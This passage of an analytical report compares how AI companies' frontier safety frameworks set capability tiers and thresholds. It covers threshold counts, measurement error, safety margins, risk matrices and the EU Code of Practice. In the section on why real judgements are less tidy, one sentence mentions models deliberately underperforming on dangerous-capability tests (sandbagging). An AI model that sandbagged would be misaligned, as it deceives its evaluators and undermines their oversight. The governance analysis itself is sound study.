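| Microsoft | Capability | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | First version, by March 2025 |
| Magic | Capability | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | First version, by March 2025 |
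| G42 | Capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | First version, by March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Use, abilities and autonomy of a product | 5 | 4, on one scale | 3 | 4 | August 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk zone | 3 | 2 | 2 per domain | Not summed | First version, July 2025 |
| xAI | Unclear since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Not countable | Not countable | June 2026 |
| Naver | No capability threshold | Not countable | Not countable | Not countable | Not countable | First version, by March 2025 |
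| Cohere | No capability threshold | Not countable | Not countable | Not countable | Not countable | First version, by March 2025 |

Some of these numbers depend on judgements that another reader might make differently:

- If a company names a threshold, the band above it counts as a named tier. Amazon therefore has one ("critical") and Google DeepMind has two ("tracked" and "critical"). Anthropic, Magic and G42 describe abilities without naming a tier.
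- Microsoft's boundary between high and critical counts as having a consequence because the security requirements rise. The rules for release are the same on both sides, so a count of release rules alone would give Microsoft three boundaries with a consequence instead of six.
- Microsoft's two new domains add nothing, because they have no thresholds yet.
- Screening tests don't count, even when they lead to more testing. This leaves out Microsoft's general benchmarks, Meta's checkpoints and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.
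- NVIDIA has one scale for the whole product, so its boundaries count once. MR1 and MR2 carry the same duty, which leaves three boundaries with a consequence. The hazard scores from 1 to 64 are not tiers.
- Magic's illustrative thresholds count in full.
- The OpenAI row covers the Preparedness Framework and not the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.
- The Shanghai total depends on how finely one divides the domains, so the table gives only the number per domain.
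- METR had the frameworks of Amazon, Magic, G42, Naver and Cohere by March 2025, and the table uses that as their latest possible date.

### Different names, similar duties

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft differ mainly in how they label the least dangerous models. OpenAI leaves everything below High unnamed, Meta calls it "moderate or lower", and Microsoft splits it into low and medium. All three also have a high tier and a critical tier, so each framework has two boundaries per domain that trigger a consequence. Counting only named tiers would give two for OpenAI, three for Meta and four for Microsoft.

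The totals of six at OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft match partly by chance. Each company has thresholds in three domains. All of them cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the third domain is self-improvement at OpenAI, loss of control at Meta and advanced autonomy at Microsoft. A company can raise its total by covering another domain, as Meta did in 2026, without making any of its scales more detailed.

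Crossing the upper boundary also has different consequences across companies. At OpenAI and Meta, reaching Critical places conditions on further development, whereas at Microsoft it raises the security requirements. Microsoft's duty to pause applies to any risk it can't sufficiently reduce, whatever the tier.

NVIDIA has five tiers but places every frontier model in one of them, MR5, because such models have a wide variety of undefined abilities. The other four tiers separate stock-monitoring software from medical software. None of the boundaries would distinguish a frontier model that can help make a biological weapon from one that cannot, unless NVIDIA restricted how people could use one of them. NVIDIA says it isn't currently developing frontier models, so the scale is more useful for its own products than for this comparison.

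### The same danger on different scales

A single threshold can cover as many dangers as two separate ones. The next table shows which tier or threshold a model would reach with each of three abilities that appear in several frameworks.

| Developer | Helps people with limited training make a known weapon | Helps experts make a new weapon | Fully automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Critical | Not covered | Critical |
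| Magic | Biological weapons threshold | Same threshold | AI research threshold |
| G42 | Biological threshold | Same threshold | Not covered |
| OpenAI | High | Critical, if the threat is highly dangerous | Critical |
| Microsoft | High or critical, depending on the person's skill | High or critical, depending on the danger | Critical |
| Meta | High or Critical, depending on when the danger begins | High or Critical, depending on when the danger begins | Tested under loss of control |
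| Google DeepMind | CBRN TCL or CCL, depending on the harm | No separate threshold | ML R&D automation level 1 |
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons threshold | Novel weapons threshold | Automated research threshold |

Every framework in the table covers the first ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published biology thresholds are slight variations on the same test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat. So companies with very different numbers of tiers largely agree on one important boundary, though their wording differs. Amazon's threshold is met only if a non-specialist could "reliably" produce and use the weapon, which is a harder test for a model to meet than OpenAI's "meaningful" help.

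The frameworks differ more on new weapons. Magic and G42 put them under the same threshold as known weapons, while OpenAI and Anthropic set a second threshold for them. Amazon and G42 each have one threshold for weapons, but only G42's covers an expert designing a new pathogen.

The meaning of "critical" varies between companies and even between domains. Amazon's critical threshold for weapons is close to OpenAI's High. Its critical threshold for AI research is close to OpenAI's Critical, because it is reached only when a model can fully automate the work. Amazon has no AI research threshold that corresponds to OpenAI's High.

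### Frameworks without a fair count

Naver and Cohere have duties under their frameworks, but these duties don't depend on a model crossing a boundary on a scale, so there are no boundaries to count. A zero would wrongly suggest that the companies have no duties. Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers misuse and loss of control, and METR found that it sets conditions for halting a release. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, protects its model weights and applies safeguards before release, but METR found no conditions for halting either release or development. Cohere's framework deals largely with more common harms, such as malware, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

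The totals also can't be used to rank the companies that have them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks of 2025 on 65 criteria, from how companies identify risks to who oversees their decisions. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, so most frameworks scored poorly whether they had many tiers or few.

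## When does an extra tier help, and when does it not?

An extra tier is useful if a company acts differently when a model reaches it and tests can show that a model has reached it. It can give earlier warning, let the company match its safeguards more closely to the danger, and show outsiders how near a model is to a serious threshold. It adds little if it carries no duties, if the company hasn't decided what to do there, or if tests can't distinguish it from the next tier.

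No general rule gives the right number of tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its example has four tiers ("acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable"), but it says the number should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and on the sources of risk in each domain.

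### Earlier warning

A lower tier helps only if the company uses the time it provides to prepare. OpenAI had almost seven months between its first High model in cybersecurity and its first Critical one, but it still had not published a Critical standard. Another tier between High and Critical would have given OpenAI a second warning before it had finished acting on the first.

How much warning a lower tier gives depends on how quickly models improve. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and models move from the lower tier to the higher one in six, the company will be three months late even if it starts as soon as models reach the lower tier. Progress can also speed up after a company has set its tier boundaries.

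Forecasts can give some of the same warning without another tier. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed combining these estimates into an industry-wide view. A forecast can come earlier than a test result, but it lacks the evidence that comes from testing an existing model.

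Early tiers should be easiest to place in cybersecurity. Caputo and colleagues expect minor harm from AI attacks to appear before major harm, because models will exploit easy flaws in weak systems before difficult ones in well-defended systems. People already report many cyberattacks, so companies could compare their test results with real events. There are fewer small biological attacks to learn from, and the first successful attack might be severe, so an early warning is more valuable in biology but harder to calibrate. When Google DeepMind added its Tracked Capability Levels in 2026, it put one in CBRN and none in cybersecurity.

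### Closer matching of safeguards

With only one boundary between tiers, a company must either set it low and apply strict safeguards to some fairly harmless models, or set it high and leave some moderately dangerous models without extra protection. Unnecessary safeguards matter too, because they cost money and restrict what people can do with a model.

Koessler and colleagues point out that many industries avoid this choice by using two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and risk below the lower one needs no further reduction. A company must make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. Critics call it vague and say it can encourage excessive caution and stifle innovation, but it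 gives companies a separate duty for risks in the middle tier.

The value of a middle tier also depends on who chooses the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe two approaches:

- A company estimates the risk from a model and how much each safeguard would reduce it, then chooses safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. In their deliberately arbitrary example, a new refusal technique cuts the dangerous help people can draw out of a model by 10% and costs $500,000.
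- A regulator specifies the safeguards for each tier, whatever they cost.

A company that can estimate risk well enough can adjust its safeguards gradually, so it may need only the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. If a regulator specifies the safeguards, models in the same tier get the same protection, and extra tiers let that protection match each model's risk more closely. Most current frameworks fall in between, because the company writes its own duties but ties them to fixed thresholds.

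Extra boundaries also affect a company's incentives. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong reasons to call a risk acceptable after they have measured it, and that setting the limit in advance makes this harder. But a limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. The temptation is strong when a framework has only one boundary and crossing it triggers a very demanding duty. Several smaller steps would reduce what a company gains by staying just below any one of them, although it would face the temptation more often.

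### Information for outsiders

A tier that imposes no requirements on the developer can still be informative, as OpenAI's Low and Medium tiers once were, but only while new models receive different ratings from one another.

A company could give readers more information by publishing its test scores beside the score at which it would become concerned. Readers could then see a model move from 40 to 55 when the level of concern is 60, even if both scores fall in the same tier. This works only while the company keeps using the same test, and several current tests have become too easy for the best models.

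Extra tiers also don't make ratings comparable across dangers. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds can use the same unit for every danger, such as expected deaths, but companies may accidentally set capability thresholds at different levels of risk. A model one tier below the top in biology could therefore be much more dangerous than a model one tier below the top in cybersecurity.

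Readers also have to trust the people who assign the tier. Frontier Risk welcomed the Tracked Capability Levels but criticised Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. An independent check on an existing boundary may give outsiders more reliable information than another boundary that only the company can assess.

### Tiers with no safeguards yet

Anthropic named ASL-4 without specifying its safeguards, and OpenAI did much the same with Critical. Such a tier may still be useful. Koessler and colleagues warn against committing to safety measures too early while AI is changing quickly, and a company that wrote detailed safeguards several years ahead might choose the wrong ones.

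A company can instead promise to stop until it knows what would be safe enough. METR found that eight of the twelve policies it compared in 2025 included conditions for halting development plans. Caputo and colleagues say that attackers can currently remove or get around safeguards, so an extremely capable model might be unacceptable whatever protections the company applies. They think a company should not release such a model unless it can make the protections much harder to defeat. The top tier then has a clear consequence, even though nobody knows how to make a model in that tier safe.

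But a duty to stop is burdensome, and a company may change the rule before having to obey it, as Anthropic did with its undefined upper levels in 2026. A tier without safeguards is therefore most useful when the duty to stop is explicit and hard for the company to revise.

### How measurement error limits the number of tiers

Companies also need tests precise enough to put a model in the right tier. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

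Suppose a test measures a model's dangerous ability in points. Its results are normally distributed around the model's true score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The models' true scores are spread evenly within a tier that has a boundary on each side. The table shows how many models the test would put in the wrong tier.

| Width of the tier | Models in the wrong tier | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
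| 40 points | 10% | 10% |
| 20 points | 20% | 20% |
| 10 points | 39% | 40% |
| 5 points | 63% | 80% |

The approximation is:

Share in the wrong tier ≈ 0.8 × error ÷ width

The test mostly misplaces models near a boundary. A model exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of scoring on either side. If its true score is 5 points inside the tier, the chance that it scores beyond that boundary is 16%, and at 10 points it is only 2%. Adding up these chances across the tier gives about 0.4 times the error, or 2 points' worth of models lost over each boundary. A tier with two boundaries loses 4 points' worth, which is 20% of a 20-point tier and 40% of a 10-point tier. (The exact multiplier is 2 ÷ √(2π), or about 0.798.)

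The approximation is too high for narrow tiers because it includes nonexistent models that are farther from the boundary than the tier's width. This barely matters for a tier 10 points wide, but for one 5 points wide the approximation gives 80% instead of the true 63%.

Splitting a tier does not make the old boundaries less reliable. If a company divides a 20-point tier in half, the share of models in the wrong tier rises from 20% to 39%. The additional 19% of models are in the correct 20-point range but the wrong half of it. So adding a tier below High would not make it harder to tell whether a model has reached High.

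How much harm the new mistakes do depends on the duties attached to each half. If the upper half requires only more testing, a mistake wastes some work or delays a test. If the company uses the split to relax safeguards for the lower half, about one model in ten would lose protections it should have kept.

### Safety margins

Caputo and colleagues recommend a buffer below each boundary so that a borderline model does not end up in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger when measurement is less precise and in the upper tiers, where mistakes are more serious. The European Commission's Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that people defeat.

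In the example, a company might add a 10-point buffer, applying a tier's duties to every model that scores no more than 10 points below the tier's lower boundary. A model exactly at the boundary would then be exempt from those duties only 2% of the time, compared with 50% without a buffer. But if the tiers are 10 points wide, the buffer covers the whole tier below, so every model that scores there receives the higher tier's duties and the lower tier has no effect. With 20-point tiers, the buffer covers only half of the lower tier.

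If a company's tests are imprecise and it wants each tier to have different duties, it has to choose between narrow tiers and a generous safety margin. Anthropic in effect used a large margin when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution in 2025.

### Why real judgements are less tidy

A real model does not have one score for danger. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, but it also judges all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, before it decides. A model may also be excellent at one part of making a weapon and poor at another. Caputo and colleagues call this a "jagged" profile and warn that tests may miss the danger it poses. Nobody can calculate a single error for a judgement of all this evidence in the way the example assumes.

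Errors also probably put models in too low a tier more often than too high a tier. Testers may fail to find the best way to use a model, and people may find it after release, which is why OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound. Some models might also deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. OpenAI's possible responses include using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

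True scores also won't be spread evenly. A company's models tend to improve from one generation to the next, so several may fall just below a boundary before one crosses it. If all the models in the example had true scores within 5 points below a boundary, about 32% would be measured above it. Errors would then be most common when the company had to decide whether new safeguards were needed.

### What research on risk matrices adds

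Other industries have been sorting risks into a few bands for longer. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell's colour, often green, yellow or red, shows how urgently to act.

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids. According to the summary quoted by Talbot, who writes about risk management, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. One reason is "range compression", in which very different risks receive the same rating. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks as more serious.

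For example, a simple matrix might rate likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and count 0.5 or more as high. A hazard would be green if both ratings were low, yellow if only one was high, and red if both were high.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yellow | 0.08 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | Green | 0.20 |

Hazard B has more than twice the expected harm of hazard A but gets the safer colour. If likelihood and severity add up to 0.9 for every hazard, as they do for A and B, every green hazard has a greater expected harm than every yellow one.

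More generally, when severe events are less likely than mild ones, a matrix can rank risks worse than a random choice would. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that it is quite common for small problems to be frequent and large ones rare.

Most AI frameworks avoid this failure because they grade capability on a single scale. It matters more for companies that combine likelihood and severity, as NVIDIA does when it scores hazards. The European Code also lets companies express risk estimates in a matrix, including one that uses only words such as "unlikely" and "high".

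Range compression affects capability tiers too, since models far apart in ability can share the label Critical. Adding a tier would separate them, but Cox also warns that too many colours or levels give "spurious resolution". A scale can then suggest that people know the difference between two risks more precisely than they do. The measurement example shows the same trade-off, because tiers narrow enough to show real differences may also show differences caused by errors in the test.

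Researchers disagree about whether to keep using risk matrices. Cox concluded that people should use them with caution and carefully explain the judgements in them, and Talbot agrees. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends avoiding matrices altogether and using fully quantitative methods.

Krisper's recommendation is still difficult to follow for AI. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. Caputo and colleagues prefer numbers where they are feasible and scenarios elsewhere, and they see cybersecurity as a promising case for numbers. The full scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions of the harm would define lower ones. A company could then add a tier wherever it can describe a distinct stage of the harm, instead of dividing a scale into equal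 parts.

### Does the European Code require more tiers?

The European Code requires tiers but sets no fixed number. For each serious danger a company identifies, called a systemic risk, it must normally define tiers that:

- depend on the model's capabilities, although the company may also use other measures such as risk estimates
- are measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

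The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. It may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the systemic risks the Code specifies.

One threshold can be enough while every model remains below it. A METR template, based on a draft of the Code, includes example wording for a single "unacceptable" tier for each risk. METR (2025) warns that a later version of the template may not fully comply with the Code, so the template is only a guide to what regulators might accept.

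The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting said they had assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

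Microsoft cited the Code as a reason for its 2026 update, which is the clearest evidence of the Code influencing a framework, but that update added no tiers. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a documented legal purpose and three numbered tiers, but this doesn't show that the law caused OpenAI to choose three instead of two. xAI also cites the Code but has not published the tiers its framework mentions.

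The Code's influence on Google DeepMind's new levels is less clear. Google DeepMind writes that version 3.1 is "informed by the broader conversation" on safety and security frameworks, but that phrase is too general to identify a cause. The new levels came nine months after the final Code, which is only weak evidence of influence.

Better evidence may exist in documents the public can't see. Companies that signed the Code must keep a changelog explaining how and why they updated their framework, and must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update. A company could therefore have recorded its reason for adding a tier without announcing that reason.

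### Have companies copied each other's tiers?

OpenAI acknowledged two influences in footnotes to version 2 of its framework, but neither concerns the number of tiers. It wrote that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which record what a model can do and whether its protections are adequate, parallel Anthropic's updated policy. It also wrote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

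Meta may have indirectly influenced OpenAI's total. OpenAI uses much the same four criteria as Meta and adds a fifth, that tests can measure the ability. Persuasion did not meet OpenAI's criteria, and dropping it removed two thresholds that carried a consequence. But OpenAI wrote its own definition of severe harm and might have dropped persuasion without Meta's example.

Several other changes happened close together without evidence that one caused another:

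| Change | Documented influence | Event close in time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes Low and Medium, April 2025 | None on the number of tiers | Anthropic had added thresholds two weeks earlier, and a draft of the European Code had called for tiers five weeks earlier |
| Microsoft updates its framework, February 2026 | The European Code and US state laws, with no change in the number of tiers | Anthropic stopped using levels for future models in the same month |
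| Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels, April 2026 | None specific | Meta had redefined its tiers ten days earlier |

The first row is weak evidence of imitation, because OpenAI removed tiers just after Anthropic had added thresholds. Meta's redefinition is also unlikely to have caused Google DeepMind's new levels. A company the size of Google probably needs more than ten days to write, review and approve a new version, and Meta had not added a lower tier to copy.

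Shared names are slightly better evidence of copying. Microsoft uses the same four tier names that OpenAI used in 2023 (low, medium, high and critical), and Meta named its upper tiers high and critical in 2025. OpenAI used these names first, so if any company copied them, it was Microsoft or Meta. But people in software security commonly use the same words to rate flaws, so the companies may all have borrowed them from there.
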